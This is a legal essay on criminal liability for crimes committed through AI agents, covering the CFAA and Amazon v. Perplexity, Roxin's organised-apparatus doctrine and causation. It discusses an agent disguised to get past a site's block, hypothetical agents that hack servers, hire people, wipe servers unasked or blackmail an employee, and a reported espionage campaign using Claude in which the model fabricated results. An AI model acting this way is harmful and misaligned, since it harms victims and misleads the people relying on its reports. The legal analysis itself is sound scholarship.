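Courts have faced similar questions about automated copying. internetcases' *When the machine gets you in trouble* compares two copyright disputes. In *Netcom* (1995), a user posted material to an online discussion group and an internet company's computers copied it automatically. The court focused on the user's choice to post it. In *Aereo* (2014), subscribers pressed a button to watch television over the internet, yet the Supreme Court held that the company had performed the programmes. On the site's reading, the cases differed because Aereo had built its whole system around the act the law restricted. The same reasoning would help a prosecutor against the maker of an agent designed to break into servers, though copyright cases cannot settle what a criminal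 statute means.

### The disguise, and other open questions

The panel declined to decide whether Perplexity had disguised the Assistant. Amazon blocked the Assistant for a time, and Perplexity allegedly responded by changing the Assistant's user-agent string. According to internetcases, this is the fact that might have changed the outcome, because a company that designs its agent to defeat a particular block is doing more than supplying a general tool.

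Wu disagrees. Amazon had objected only to the shoppers' choice of software and had not cancelled their passwords, so Wu considers such a block closer to a term of service than to a locked door. *Van Buren* left open whether limits in contracts and policies count under the CFAA or only technical ones do. Even if Wu is right about the statute, disguise is useful evidence of what someone knew. A manager who told his agent to look like an ordinary browser would struggle to claim he thought the agent was welcome.

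The panel also left open whether, on other facts, Perplexity might control the Assistant so closely that Perplexity itself gained entry. Wu points out that some agents, including one from OpenAI, work from a virtual computer that the provider runs, so the provider's machine contacts the website. Wu thinks liability should depend on whom the agent was acting for, not on where the software runs. Under Wu's approach, an agent that follows its user's directions would presumptively have the user's permission, unless the provider was using the session for its own purposes.

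EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief supporting Perplexity, welcomed the ruling's finding that users operate the tool. The Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, backed Amazon's request for a rehearing. It complained that the panel had left companies unsure when they are responsible for their agents' actions and had ignored evidence of Perplexity's control, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The Ninth Circuit left the ruling in place on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

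### Version A after the ruling

The panel did not find any user guilty. Amazon's claim was civil, and no shopper was a party to it. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) stresses that the appeal concerned only a preliminary injunction and that the panel did not decide whether Perplexity lacked authorisation. The panel also limited its holding to the Assistant's dealings with Amazon on the evidence before it.

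Still, a criminal charge uses the same word, "access", and the reasoning helps a prosecutor in version A. If a shopper accesses Amazon when the Assistant does the clicking, the manager accesses the rival's server when his agent logs in. His agent runs on his work computer, so the connection to the rival's server comes from the user's side, as it did with Comet. Unlike the shoppers, who had their own accounts, he had no right to be on the server. Even Wu's presumption would not help him, because he had no permission for the agent to inherit. The prosecutor would not need to prove the $5,000 loss that Amazon needed for its civil claim.

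The defence would argue that a shopper knows which site the Assistant is visiting and roughly what it will do there, while the manager did not know how the agent would get in. It could also invoke the rule of lenity. Neither argument looks strong, because the manager named the server and asked for a break-in. If a court held that only the agent's actions counted as access, the prosecutor could rely on section 2(b) of the federal code, because the manager wilfully caused the login and the wording does not require a human intermediary.

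If the manager had used an agent running on the provider's computers, the panel's reasoning would be less helpful, because the provider's machine would make the connection. It would be odd for him to escape liability on that ground, since hackers often work from rented servers and prosecutors charge the hacker, not the company that rented out the machine. A provider that did not know about the break-in would also lack the intent that the CFAA requires.

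Coco's answer is therefore better for version A, and a prosecutor has little reason to call the AI agent an innocent agent. The label becomes useful again when the AI agent brings in a human being. Suppose the AI agent finds a password but cannot get past a test that keeps out bots. It hires a freelancer online and tells him that the rival wants someone to check its login page. He signs in and downloads the list. Like the deceived trainee, the freelancer is the innocent person that the rule in a Model Penal Code state requires, and the AI agent is still a tool, which the manager used to deceive him. An English prosecutor might have more trouble proving the intent that the Law Commission's draft requires, because the manager may never have imagined that the AI agent would hire anybody.

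## Is running many agents like commanding an organised hierarchy?

Unlike the deceived freelancer, a soldier who shoots an unarmed civilian on orders is usually guilty, and under the ordinary rules his guilt makes the person who gave the order an accessory or an instigator rather than a principal. German lawyers have a further doctrine, control of an organised apparatus, under which a leader is a principal in crimes that guilty subordinates carry out. Someone who runs fifty AI agents looks a little like such a leader, because he gives one order, the agents divide up the work, and he may never find out which of them did what.

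### Roxin's theory

Claus Roxin, a German professor of criminal law, published the theory in 1963, when West German courts were struggling with the Nazi murders. An Israeli court had recently convicted Adolf Eichmann, who organised the transport of Jews to the death camps. Calling such a man an instigator or a helper didn't seem to describe what he had done. But the men who did the killing were hardly his tools, since they knew what they were doing and were guilty of murder themselves.

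German courts sometimes avoided this difficulty by playing down the killer's part. In 1962 the Federal Court of Justice tried Bohdan Stashinsky, a Soviet agent who had killed two Ukrainian exiles in Munich with a poison spray. The judges regarded the officials in Moscow who had ordered the killings as the real murderers, convicted Stashinsky only of helping them, and sentenced him to eight years in prison.

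Roxin proposed treating both the leader and the killer as principals. A leader who commands a functioning organisation does not need to deceive or threaten anyone. If one member refuses to kill, another will take his place, so the leader controls whether the crime happens even though the killer controls his own actions. German lawyers call the leader the "perpetrator behind the perpetrator".

In its later form the theory has four conditions. The leader must have the power to command. The organisation must operate outside the law, at least for the crimes in question, because in a law-abiding organisation an order to kill is an aberration and a subordinate who refuses it can expect support. The people who carry out the orders must be replaceable. They must also be much readier to commit the crime than an outsider would be, which many courts describe as near-automatic obedience.

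### The border killings

The Federal Court of Justice (BGH) adopted the doctrine three decades later. The leading case, BGH (1994), concerned Heinz Keßler, Fritz Streletz and Hans Albrecht, three members of East Germany's National Defence Council, which was in charge of the country's defence and security. Seven people had died trying to cross to the West between 1971 and 1989. Five of them set off mines, and border guards shot the other two. The guards had orders to prevent every crossing by any means. In 1984 two of them shot a 20-year-old on a ladder at the Berlin Wall, and he bled to death because it took two hours to get him to a hospital. Their superiors praised them and complained only about how much ammunition they had used.

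None of the three defendants had laid a mine or fired a shot, but the defence minister's yearly orders to the border troops had to be based on the Council's decisions, and the Council had repeatedly voted to keep or extend the minefields. The defendants knew what the mines did. At a ministry meeting in 1971, Keßler asked whether the devices could fire hard rubber balls instead, and Erich Honecker, the party leader, decided to leave them unchanged.

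The regional court in Berlin convicted Keßler and Streletz of instigating manslaughter and Albrecht of aiding it. It refused to apply Roxin's theory, partly because it did not think East Germany was comparable to Hitler's dictatorship and partly because the guard made the final decision on whether and how to shoot. Officers could even switch off the mines when they needed to.

The BGH convicted all three as indirect perpetrators. It kept the general rule that a person who acts through someone who knows the facts and is fully responsible is not normally a principal, but it made an exception for leaders whose contribution leads "almost automatically" to the crime because the organisation follows regular procedures. The leader must know this, exploit the subordinates' unconditional readiness to commit the crime, and want the result as the product of his own conduct. The judges thought it enough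 that the leader knew the guard's final decision would be no obstacle. They added that people who act through a deceived or insane intermediary often have much less control over the outcome than such leaders, yet everyone accepts that they are principals.

This formula is looser than Roxin's because it requires neither replaceable subordinates nor an organisation detached from the law. The judges applied it to states, mafia-like groups and commercial enterprises, and said it could also solve the problem of responsibility in running a business. They gave little explanation beyond citing earlier rulings. In one of these, the BGH had held a company's managing directors guilty of causing bodily harm through a dangerous product, without asking whether the people who distributed it knew of the danger. In BGH (1999), the court repeated the formula in a case against members of the Politburo, the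 ruling party's leadership.

Roxin objected to the extension to business because an ordinary firm operates within the law, so an employee whose boss tells him to commit fraud can refuse and expect a court to protect his job. Still, the extension has an obvious appeal. Wittig, in *Corporate Responsibility for Transnational Human Rights Violations under German Criminal Law*, describes companies that take part in crimes in unstable regions while the people who control them economically, and the profits, are in Europe or North America.

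### Fujimori and Katanga

Courts outside Germany have used the doctrine too, most famously in Peru. In April 2009 its Supreme Court sentenced the former president, Alberto Fujimori, to 25 years in prison for killings by the Colina group, a squad drawn from military intelligence. The squad shot dead fifteen people at a party in the Barrios Altos district of Lima in 1991, and abducted and murdered nine students and a professor from La Cantuta university in 1992. Prosecutors had no written order from Fujimori. The judges inferred his control from circumstantial evidence, including his position as head of the armed forces and the protection the killers received, and convicted him as an indirect perpetrator. Members of a small specialist squad are less obviously replaceable than conscripts on a border, so the case for his control depended more on the finding that they were ready to kill.

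Peruvian courts had already applied the doctrine outside the state, to Abimael Guzmán, leader of the Shining Path guerrillas. Such groups are often less rigidly organised than an army, so courts have asked whether the leader could in practice rely on his orders being obeyed.

Judges at the International Criminal Court (ICC) first examined the doctrine in 2008, when they confirmed the charges against Germain Katanga and Mathieu Ngudjolo. Prosecutors accused the two Congolese militia leaders of planning a joint attack on the village of Bogoro in 2003, in which fighters killed around two hundred people. The judges accepted that a leader can secure near-automatic compliance by having many interchangeable fighters, and suggested that strict and violent training could have the same effect. But the fighters came from different ethnic groups, and each group obeyed only its own commander. The judges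 therefore combined two doctrines, an approach lawyers call indirect co-perpetration. Each man controlled his own militia, and because the two had agreed on a common plan, each was also responsible for what the other's fighters did.

The prosecution did not prove the structure it had alleged. The trial judges acquitted Ngudjolo in 2012. In 2014 a majority found that the evidence did not show that Katanga's militia was an organised apparatus under his control at the time of the attack. They instead convicted him as an accessory for contributing to the crimes of a group with a common purpose, and sentenced him to twelve years. Proving control of an organisation requires detailed evidence of how it worked, and informal militias leave few records.

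### Objections and replies

The oldest objection is that a person cannot be both fully responsible for a killing and somebody else's tool. The BGH set out this view at length. Its supporters, who include Hans-Heinrich Jescheck and Günther Jakobs, two of Germany's best-known criminal lawyers, would convict the leader as a co-perpetrator or, in some cases, as an instigator. Roxin answers that co-perpetrators decide on a crime together and share the work, whereas a minister and a border guard may not even know the other exists, and belonging to the same organisation doesn't mean they made a joint decision.

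Critics also doubt that subordinates are replaceable at the moment they must act. If a border guard deliberately misses a refugee at night and no other guard is there to shoot, the refugee escapes. Roxin's defenders reply that the leader controls the border as a whole and doesn't need to control each guard. That reply works well for a policy of stopping whoever tries to cross, but less well for an order to kill one named person on one occasion.

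Another complaint is that the ICC has read a German theory into the Rome Statute's article on perpetrators, which doesn't mention control. Judge Christine Van den Wyngaert made this point when Ngudjolo was acquitted, and saw no basis in the Statute for indirect co-perpetration. Tan (2019) explains in *The Rome Statute as Evidence of Customary International Law* that the ICC treats it as part of the article on perpetrators. Jens David Ohlin, an American scholar of international criminal law, objected in 2012 that courts can't simply add one doctrine to the other. Control explains why Katanga might be responsible for his own fighters, and an agreement explains why he might be responsible for what Ngudjolo did, but holding him responsible for Ngudjolo's fighters, who would never have obeyed him, takes a further argument. The court answered that each commander contributed his militia to the plan,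 as one burglar brings the ladder and another the van.

In the border case, reclassifying Keßler and Streletz from instigators to principals did not change their sentences. Only Albrecht, whom the regional court had treated as a helper, received a longer one. *Indirect Perpetration Theory* (2015) defends the doctrine as an accurate description of the liability of leaders who control fully responsible subordinates, and considers that accuracy important to the ICC's work. It concedes that criminal law may not deter heads of state. If it does not, much of the doctrine's value lies in accurately describing who did what.

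### A user with fifty agents

Suppose the sales manager has fifty rivals instead of one. He tells a lead agent to break into all their servers and copy their customer lists. The lead agent then starts a separate agent for each rival.

The manager commands the agents in the sense that he can give them orders, redirect them or stop them. But the provider keeps part of the control. It can bar certain actions, decide when the agents must stop for approval and close his account halfway through the job. Sharing power does not rule out control, since the Defence Council members shared theirs with Honecker and were still convicted. But they all supported the same policy, whereas a provider that forbids hacking is working against the manager. He would have much fuller control over an open-weight model, whose parameters he can download and run on his own machines, where its maker can't monitor it.

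The agents are easier to replace than soldiers because the manager can start another copy in seconds. But Roxin's argument depends on the replacement doing what the first man refused to do. Agents running on the same model will often refuse the same request for the same reason, so another copy may be no more willing, and the manager might have to switch to a different model. In that respect, identical agents are less useful to a leader than soldiers. Soldiers differ in courage and conscience, so one may obey an order that another refused.

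Agents do not always obey, but their refusals are a weak barrier. Krook describes a test in which researchers from CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as people planning violent attacks. Eight out of ten chatbots helped them in more than half of their responses. Agents that have to take the steps themselves may behave differently from chatbots answering questions. Krook also warns that agents which are safe individually may not be safe together, because they can reinforce one another's mistakes and bad choices. A manager with fifty agents may therefore get more or less crime than he ordered. But the doctrine has never required perfect obedience, and some of the people who set off East German mines still reached the West.

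The agents fit least well with the idea of an organisation detached from the law. A commercial provider normally trains its model to refuse at least some crimes, whereas a death squad trains its recruits to commit them. A fraud ring running an open-weight model with its refusals removed would come much closer. The ICC's suggestion that harsh training can secure obedience would also fit such a model, although the training would have changed its behaviour without violence.

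### Is the doctrine needed if the agent cannot be guilty?

The manager running fifty agents is not like the leader of an organised hierarchy. Roxin had to explain how a leader could be a principal even though the guard who harmed the victim was also guilty. The manager has no guilty subordinate, so if he orders fifty break-ins to the servers, he commits them himself, using the agents as tools. The German rule requires a human intermediary, and using many agents does not meet that requirement.

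The border case illustrates the difference, because mines caused most of the deaths. The BGH identified the intermediaries as the soldiers who had laid the mines and the officers who had ordered them to. It did not ask whether a mine was an obedient subordinate. If East Germany had used AI-controlled guns, the court could likewise have looked for the people who had installed them.

Ohlin's objection to combining doctrines also no longer applies. If two managers agree to attack a rival and each brings twenty-five agents, they are ordinary joint offenders. Neither has human staff whose free choices the other would have to answer for.

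Some writers still find the doctrine attractive for autonomous weapons, because it makes a commander's guilt independent of the executor's. Ohlin argues that a commander can be guilty of perpetrating a war crime through such a weapon whatever the machine's moral status. That would be useful if courts one day recognised machines as culpable agents. Until then, direct perpetration leads to the same result with fewer assumptions. Borrowing from the law on groups would also create problems. Coco points out that the Rome Statute's rule on helping a group with a common purpose, under which Katanga was convicted, refers to a "group of persons". The rule would not cover someone who helped a group of AI agents unless there were people behind them.

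The US Sentencing Guidelines raise a similar difficulty. They have long recommended a higher sentence for someone who organises or leads criminal activity with five or more participants, but they define a participant as a person who is criminally responsible, so fifty AI agents would not count towards the five. The increase also applies if the activity was "otherwise extensive", and a prosecutor could still argue for it on that ground.

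The border judgment is more helpful on two practical points. The first is how much detail a person must know. When the BGH considered whether the defendants were also guilty of instigation under East German law, it held that it was enough for them to know that refugees could die because of the measures they had set in motion. They did not need to know the place, time, victim or guard involved in each death. By the same reasoning, a manager who ordered fifty break-ins would be unlikely to be acquitted because he didn't know which agent entered which server.

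The other issue is how to count the crimes. The BGH held that the number of offences depends on each participant's own contribution, so a leader who votes once may commit one offence even if his subordinates commit several. The trial court had not established which vote led to which death, so the BGH treated all seven deaths as a single offence but allowed the sentence to reflect the number of deaths. On that reasoning, a manager in Germany who sends one instruction to fifty agents, each of which harms a different person, may have committed one offence. He may commit further offences if he keeps sending new instructions.

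### Leaders whose staff run the agents

The doctrine becomes relevant again when a leader's human subordinates are the ones using agents. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model in an espionage campaign. According to Krook, they aimed at thirty targets around the world and succeeded in a few cases. The people chose the targets, set up the framework for the attacks and approved the most important steps. Claude examined the targets' systems, tested them for weaknesses, extracted data and documented its findings. Krook thinks the work would otherwise have taken a whole team of hackers. Anthropic found that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or made them up, so the hackers had to check its work.

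The hackers at the keyboard are the easiest to classify. They wanted the break-ins and used Claude to carry them out, so they are direct perpetrators, at least where the law on access allows it. If an official ordered the break-ins, that official has guilty human subordinates, which is the situation Roxin had in mind. It makes no difference whether the subordinates type the commands themselves or use an AI agent. A German prosecutor would try to show that the official could count on the orders being carried out, no matter who was on duty.

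The official might reply that spying on foreigners was lawful at home. East Germany's leaders also relied on their own state's practice, but the BGH rejected that justification because the practice so obviously and intolerably violated elementary justice and human rights. Copying a company's files is far less grave, so that reasoning probably would not work. A prosecutor in the country where the servers are would do better to rely on that country's law. Similarly, when a man set off a mine but died in a West German hospital, the BGH applied West German law directly because the death occurred on West German soil.

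Agents may also make Roxin's doctrine less useful by reducing the number of people an organisation needs. An apparatus with hundreds of interchangeable hackers fits his theory well. If an official has three skilled operators and many agents, the replaceable parts are mostly software, and losing one operator could delay the whole campaign. But the ordinary rules usually work for a team that small, because the official knows the operators and has agreed on a plan with them. Coco gives the example of an analyst who hides an AI targeting system's mistakes, an engineer who overrides its safeguards and a general who authorises the strike. All three are co-perpetrators if they act together intentionally and the plan would fail if any one of them dropped out. American prosecutors would probably charge a conspiracy without considering who controlled whom.

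The same question arises in a company if a sales director orders his staff to use agents against competitors. The BGH's remark about business would allow a German court to treat him as a principal, while Roxin would call him an instigator unless the firm had become a criminal organisation. An instigator faces the same range of sentences as a principal, so the prosecutor may have little reason to argue that he is a principal. The distinction would matter more for a senior manager who only approved a budget or a policy, because a court that did not treat him as a principal might treat him as a helper, as the regional court treated Albrecht.

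### People hired by agents

An agent that can pay strangers online adds people at the bottom of the hierarchy instead of the middle. Krook describes RentAHuman, a website where AI agents advertise jobs for people. The jobs include taking photographs, attending meetings and, in one listing, bringing an agent's user a cold Pepsi outside a club in Barcelona. Krook treats the site as a prototype and notes that some users have called it a scam, but it shows that the arrangement is technically possible.

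In Krook's multi-agent scenario, a user instructs several agents, which bring in further agents, which hire people. Each branch may know only its own part of the plan, as in a terrorist organisation divided into cells. For a bank robbery, an agent could hire one person to rent a van, a second to drive it and a third to teach the user to pick locks, and none of them would need to know about the bank. As Krook reads existing law, those who knew nothing of the crime are innocent and those who knew enough are guilty, perhaps including those who suspected a crime and deliberately did not ask.

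The freelancer who logged in to the rival's server was deceived. Suppose instead that he recognises the password as stolen but downloads the list anyway because the pay is good. He is now guilty himself, so in England the manager is at most an accessory to the login. An American prosecutor could still use section 2(b) against the manager.

Roxin's doctrine might make the manager a principal in Germany. Freelancers are replaceable, since if the first one declines, the agent can ask a hundred more in an afternoon, and one of them will probably accept. The 1994 judgment also mentions "business-like" structures with regular procedures. The BGH pointed out that its solution made it unnecessary to settle whether the person who carried out the act was in good faith, which would save a prosecutor a great deal of work in a case involving twenty hired strangers in several countries.

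The argument is still weak. A freelancer on a website belongs to no organisation, takes only the orders he accepts, and can leave without consequences. German lawyers usually treat a client who hires a contract killer as an instigator, even if plenty of other killers would have taken the job. Being able to find a willing killer doesn't mean the client can rely on obedience. The BGH's willingness to extend the doctrine to outsiders who exploit an existing apparatus doesn't help the argument either. The court had in mind a case in which an informer's truthful report led judges to pass an unlawful death sentence, which nobody carried out. That informer was using a state apparatus that was itself acting unlawfully, and even a badly run website for odd jobs isn't comparable.

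Instigation is the better charge. Coco explains that in international criminal law a person can instigate a crime through an intermediary, without having any relationship with the perpetrator or knowing who it will be. The instigation must have influenced the perpetrator's decision to commit the crime. An offer of money from the manager's agent could influence that decision as well as one from the manager himself, since the agent is only his means of making it. But the manager must know that he is prompting somebody to commit a crime. If it never occurred to him that the agent would hire anyone, a prosecutor would have to charge him over the break-in he ordered instead, for instance as an attempt.

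A long chain of agents makes it harder to find a user who ordered a crime, and harder to prove what he said, but it gives him no defence if the evidence survives. The Defence Council sat several levels above the guards, and its members did not know who would shoot or whom they would hit. The BGH did not accept this distance as an excuse, and observed that responsibility often grows the further someone is from the scene. Krook thinks that as agents create further agents, the original instruction becomes so remote that intent and foreseeability are impossible to establish. That is too pessimistic where the user ordered the crime, but much better founded where he asked for something lawful and his agents, several steps later, hired someone to do something else.

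### Command responsibility

Roxin's doctrine applies to leaders who want the crime, but international law also has a separate rule for leaders who let it happen, known as command or superior responsibility. According to Coco, the superior must have had effective control over the subordinates who committed the crime, must have known of it or had reason to know, and must have failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it or punish them. The Rome Statute requires only that a military commander "should have known", but for a civilian superior the prosecutor must show that the superior knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

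Some scholars would apply the rule to commanders of autonomous systems. Coco is doubtful, because control over a weapon is different in kind from authority over a person, and because the rule requires a subordinate who commits a crime, which a machine can't do. Part of the rule would also make no sense, since nobody can submit an AI agent to the authorities for punishment. So in Coco's example of the general whose weapon bombs a school, a prosecutor would have to show that the general himself was a perpetrator, even though he may only have been careless or indifferent.

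The rule does apply when human subordinates misuse AI. A commander who learns that his officers are using a targeting system to attack civilians, and does nothing, can be liable for their crimes. It is less clear what he should have known if the officers relied on a system that behaved in a way nobody had seen before. Coco leaves open whether courts would expect commanders to understand the technology or only to pay reasonable attention.

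Agents might make it easier to prove that a superior could have acted. Jean-Pierre Bemba was a Congolese politician whose militia had committed murder and rape in the Central African Republic. He won his appeal at the ICC in 2018, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to how hard it was to investigate his troops from another country. A superior whose staff run agents on the organisation's own systems can often read the logs and cut off access from his desk. He would not have that control over an open-weight model that a subordinate had copied to a private machine.

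This rule doesn't apply to the sales director, because it covers only international crimes such as genocide and war crimes. National law may put him under a similar duty, but the prosecutor has to find a duty that fits his case. One ruling the BGH cited in the border case concerned a mayor who had failed to stop local landowners from discharging untreated sewage. The mayor was himself guilty of water pollution because his office obliged him to act.

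## When does the agent's own choice break the link to the person?

Unlike the mayor, who was guilty because he failed to act, the sales manager gave the agent an instruction, so a prosecutor has to connect that instruction with the harm. It is easy to prove that the instruction was a factual cause of whatever happened on the rival's server, because the agent would never have gone near the server without it. But the invention of the internet was also a factual cause, so courts need a further test to decide which causes count. The defence will argue that the agent's own decision was an intervening act.

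Copying the list in version A leaves the original in place, so the example needs a more serious harm. Suppose the agent copies the list as ordered and then, unasked, wipes the server to cover its tracks. English courts would ask who made the later choice, while many American courts would ask how predictable it was.

### Free choices in English law

The English rule owes much to *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the Oxford legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. In their view, a person who acts freely, deliberately and with knowledge of the facts starts a new chain of causes. Whoever tempted or equipped that person does not count as having caused the harm, though he may still be guilty as an accessory.

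The House of Lords applied the rule strictly in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who had asked for something to make him sleep, according to the journal note *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008). Kennedy told him to take care not to go to sleep permanently. The man injected himself, handed back the empty syringe and died. Kennedy knew of the danger, but the judges quashed his manslaughter conviction and held that someone who supplies a drug never causes the death of "a fully informed and responsible adult" who chooses to take it.

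A later case tested what "informed" means. Benjamin Field pretended to love Peter Farquhar, a retired teacher, and persuaded him to change his will. Field wanted him dead. Farquhar died in 2015 after drinking whisky on top of a prescribed sedative, and a jury convicted Field of murder. Field's first appeal failed in 2021. According to the Court of Appeal's later judgment, *R v. Benjamin Field* (2026), the judges in the first appeal compared Farquhar to a weak swimmer whose companion encourages him into the water with a false promise of rescue. The swimmer doesn't know how dangerous the swim is, and the judges thought Farquhar didn't know how dangerous his drinking was.

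The 2026 court disagreed and quashed the conviction because Farquhar knew he was drinking whisky, and Field's secret wish did not change the act. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld that decision in December 2026 and confirmed that *Kennedy* is still good law, as Scottish Legal News' *Supreme Court dismisses Crown appeal over causation in Benjamin Field murder case* reports.

The ruling matters for people whom agents hire. The freelancer who recognises the stolen password makes an informed choice, even if nobody tells him why the manager wants the list.

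Like a dog, the agent is not a responsible adult, so its decision to wipe the server can't break the chain of causation in the way the heroin user's decision did. This is true however capable the agent is, so making it more autonomous doesn't help the manager.

The manager is not necessarily the cause of everything the agent does, because Hart and Honoré also allowed coincidences to break the chain of causation. In their example, a man knocks another to the ground, and a falling tree kills the victim as he lies there. The attacker did not cause the death, although no human choice came between the blow and the tree. A similar coincidence might occur if a faulty update from the provider scrambled an agent's commands halfway through a job. An English court could then treat the agent's behaviour as an abnormal event without deciding whether a machine can choose.

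### Should greater autonomy change the answer?

The English rule respects people's autonomy by treating their actions as their own. Some agents now weigh alternatives, turn down requests and form plans that their users would never have thought of. If that kind of independence is what makes the heroin user's decision his own, it seems arbitrary to treat the agent's decision as a natural event. It also seems unfair to the manager, who may be less able to predict what the agent will do than what a trainee would do, yet only the trainee's informed choice would protect him.

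*Operational Agency* describes how this independence can obscure the link to a person. For example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates further agents that copy large amounts of protected material. The user's general request seems remote from any particular act of copying. The article proposes examining the agent's goals, predictions and safeguards as evidence of the human choices behind them, and does not conclude that the machine should take the blame.

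Whether an intermediary's choice breaks the chain has never depended on how complicated or unpredictable the intermediary is. In the laudanum case, the nurse's young son acted unprompted, and the mother was still guilty. Children, deceived adults and people with serious mental illness all make choices, sometimes surprising ones. Because they are not responsible for the harm, their choices don't break the chain. An AI agent isn't responsible for the harm either, so its choices don't break it.

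Some people would add that if an agent's choices broke the chain, a criminal could protect himself by buying the most autonomous agent available and giving it the vaguest instructions. That is a good reason for a legislature to act, but it doesn't show that a particular defendant caused the harm. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) notes that California already bars people who develop, modify or use AI from relying on its autonomy alone as a defence, though it discusses this rule in connection with civil claims. The argument from responsibility is stronger support for holding that the chain is unbroken, because it explains the existing cases. It would fail only if the law began to treat machines as answerable for what they do, in which case the manager could rely on *Kennedy*.

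### Foreseeable events and ordinary ones

American courts often ask whether the intervening event was reasonably foreseeable. The Model Penal Code uses a related test for many result crimes, under which the actual result must not be "too remote or accidental" to bear fairly on the defendant's guilt. Foreseeability depends on what a sensible observer could have expected, while the defendant's own state of mind is considered under the mental element.

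*People v. Kibbe* (1974), from New York's highest court, illustrates the approach. Two robbers left a drunk man without his glasses beside a dark, snowy road, and a speeding truck killed him. The driver chose how to drive, but a collision was foreseeable, so the robbers were guilty of murder. Another person's free choice doesn't automatically protect a defendant either. In *Commonwealth v. Catalina* (1990), unlike in *Kennedy*, the highest court in Massachusetts allowed prosecutors to charge a heroin seller with manslaughter over a buyer's death, although the buyer had taken the drug herself.

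On this test an agent's choice can break the chain, since the court needs only a sufficiently strange event between the defendant and the harm, not a responsible person. The difficulty is deciding how generally to describe what happened. Hardly anyone could have predicted that this agent would wipe this server with this command, but almost anyone could predict that an agent told to break in might do some damage. Yao reports a proposal to use the general description, so that it is enough that agents are known to go wrong. Yao accepts that this would help to show that somebody owed a duty of care, but doubts that it can divide the blame between user and developer.

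Criminal courts have a reason to describe the risk more carefully. If foreseeing that "AI systems sometimes misbehave" were enough, every act by an agent would be foreseeable and the test would exclude nothing. A description such as "damage to the server the agent was told to enter" is narrower but still covers wiping the server. In *Are Programmers in or out of Control*, a study of self-driving cars and autonomous weapons, Bo similarly links causation to a particular risk, asking whether the programmer could understand and foresee it and whether dealing with it was part of the programmer's job.

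Choosing the description is partly a judgment about fairness, as the Supreme Court of Canada acknowledged in October 2026 in a civil case, *Hemmings v Padmore*. Plaxton (2026) reports in *The dustbin of history* that the judges unanimously rejected the phrase "legal causation". They prefer "remoteness", because only factual causation is strictly about causes, and the rest is about how far liability should reach.

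English law has a further test for some offences, which comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (1998). The company kept a diesel tank in a yard that drained straight into a river. A low wall around the tank would have contained a spill, but the company had fitted a pipe that carried the diesel past it. An unknown person opened the tap, and the diesel reached the river. The judges held that the company had caused the pollution.

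Lord Hoffmann asked whether the stranger's act was a normal fact of life or something extraordinary. Ordinary vandalism does not break the chain of causation, but a terrorist attack might. According to the Estates Gazette summary, a normal event leaves the defendant responsible "even if it was not foreseeable". The test therefore differs from the American one. Local vandals may be an ordinary hazard even if nobody could have predicted what they would do to this tap.

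*Empress* seems to contradict *Kennedy*, since whoever opened the tap presumably did so freely. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that the answer to a causal question depends on the rule under which the court is assigning responsibility. The company faced a strict offence, which requires no fault and which Parliament had created to protect rivers from people who store dangerous liquids. The judges in *Kennedy* refused to extend Hoffmann's test to homicide. Cherkassky complains that English courts have applied causation inconsistently, and cites *Kennedy* as an example. Some inconsistency is probably unavoidable if the answer changes with the offence.

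Defendants have had little success using machine failures as an excuse under *Empress*. When a tyre on a dairy company's vehicle blew out and the accident led to water pollution, the company argued that the chain of events was extraordinary. The High Court disagreed but allowed the company to rely on a separate statutory defence, according to CMS's *A selection of recent cases in environment and health & safety law*. An agent using a password it has found might have seemed extraordinary a few years ago. If agents do this often enough, it will become an ordinary hazard of using them, and an English court applying *Empress* to a strict offence would stop accepting it as an excuse. Hacking isn't a strict offence, however, so the *Kennedy* rule is more likely to apply to the manager.

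### A different method, victim or crime

Under German law, the agent's decision cannot break the causal chain as such, because every factual cause counts as a cause, however many people make choices afterwards. Lawyers instead limit liability by asking whether the defendant created a risk that the law disapproves of and whether that risk led to the result. Courts also consider the mental element by asking whether events departed substantially from what the defendant intended. *Criminal Liability in Offenses Involving Autonomous Systems Driven by Artificial Intelligence* (Kızılırmak, 2025), a study based mainly on German law, treats control as central to liability and examines what happens when machines take over some of it.

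An established rule covers human intermediaries who go beyond the plan. If the trainee goes in to download a list and deliberately wipes the server as well, the manager is not the principal in the wiping, because he neither controlled nor intended it. He could be guilty of negligence if the law punishes the negligent form of the offence. A German court would not apply this rule directly to an AI agent, because an agent is a tool and not a person. The court would still have to decide how much of what the agent did was part of the manager's plan.

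A manager rarely escapes responsibility because the agent used a method he didn't expect. In a standard textbook example, a man throws his victim off a bridge to drown him, but the victim hits a pillar and dies before he reaches the water. This is still an intentional killing, because a fall of that kind can easily end that way. Similarly, a manager who expected the agent to guess a password is still responsible if it got in through a flaw in the login page. He left the method open, so his plan covers any ordinary way of breaking in. Suppose, though, that the agent got the password by threatening to publish an employee's medical records. This is a new method of breaking in, but it is also blackmail, which the manager did not order.

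Courts have argued since 1859 about whether someone who orders a killing is responsible when the killer mistakes another person for the target. That year, a Prussian court convicted a timber merchant named Rosahl of instigating murder. He had hired a worker named Rose to kill a carpenter, but Rose, lying in wait at dusk, shot a schoolboy by mistake. Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached the same result in 1990, when a farmer hired a man to kill his son and the killer shot a neighbour. The court reasoned that the mix-up was within what people could expect from ordinary experience.

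Scholars disagree about whether this also holds for someone who works through an innocent intermediary. Some compare the mistake to a shot that misses its target, which German law treats as an attempt against the intended victim and at most negligence towards the person hit. Others ask whose job it was to identify the victim, an approach that suits agents better. If the manager told the agent to find the rival's server and it confused two companies with similar names, he had left the identification to the agent and accepted the risk of a mix-up. If he gave it the exact address and it entered another company's server because of a fault, the case looks much more like a missed shot. He might then escape punishment, because negligent hacking is not an offence in Germany and the law has traditionally not punished an attempt at the basic offence.

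Britain's Computer Misuse Act avoids this difficulty because, under section 1, the defendant's intent need not be directed at any particular computer. A manager who sends his agent to break into one server is guilty even if the agent enters a different one.

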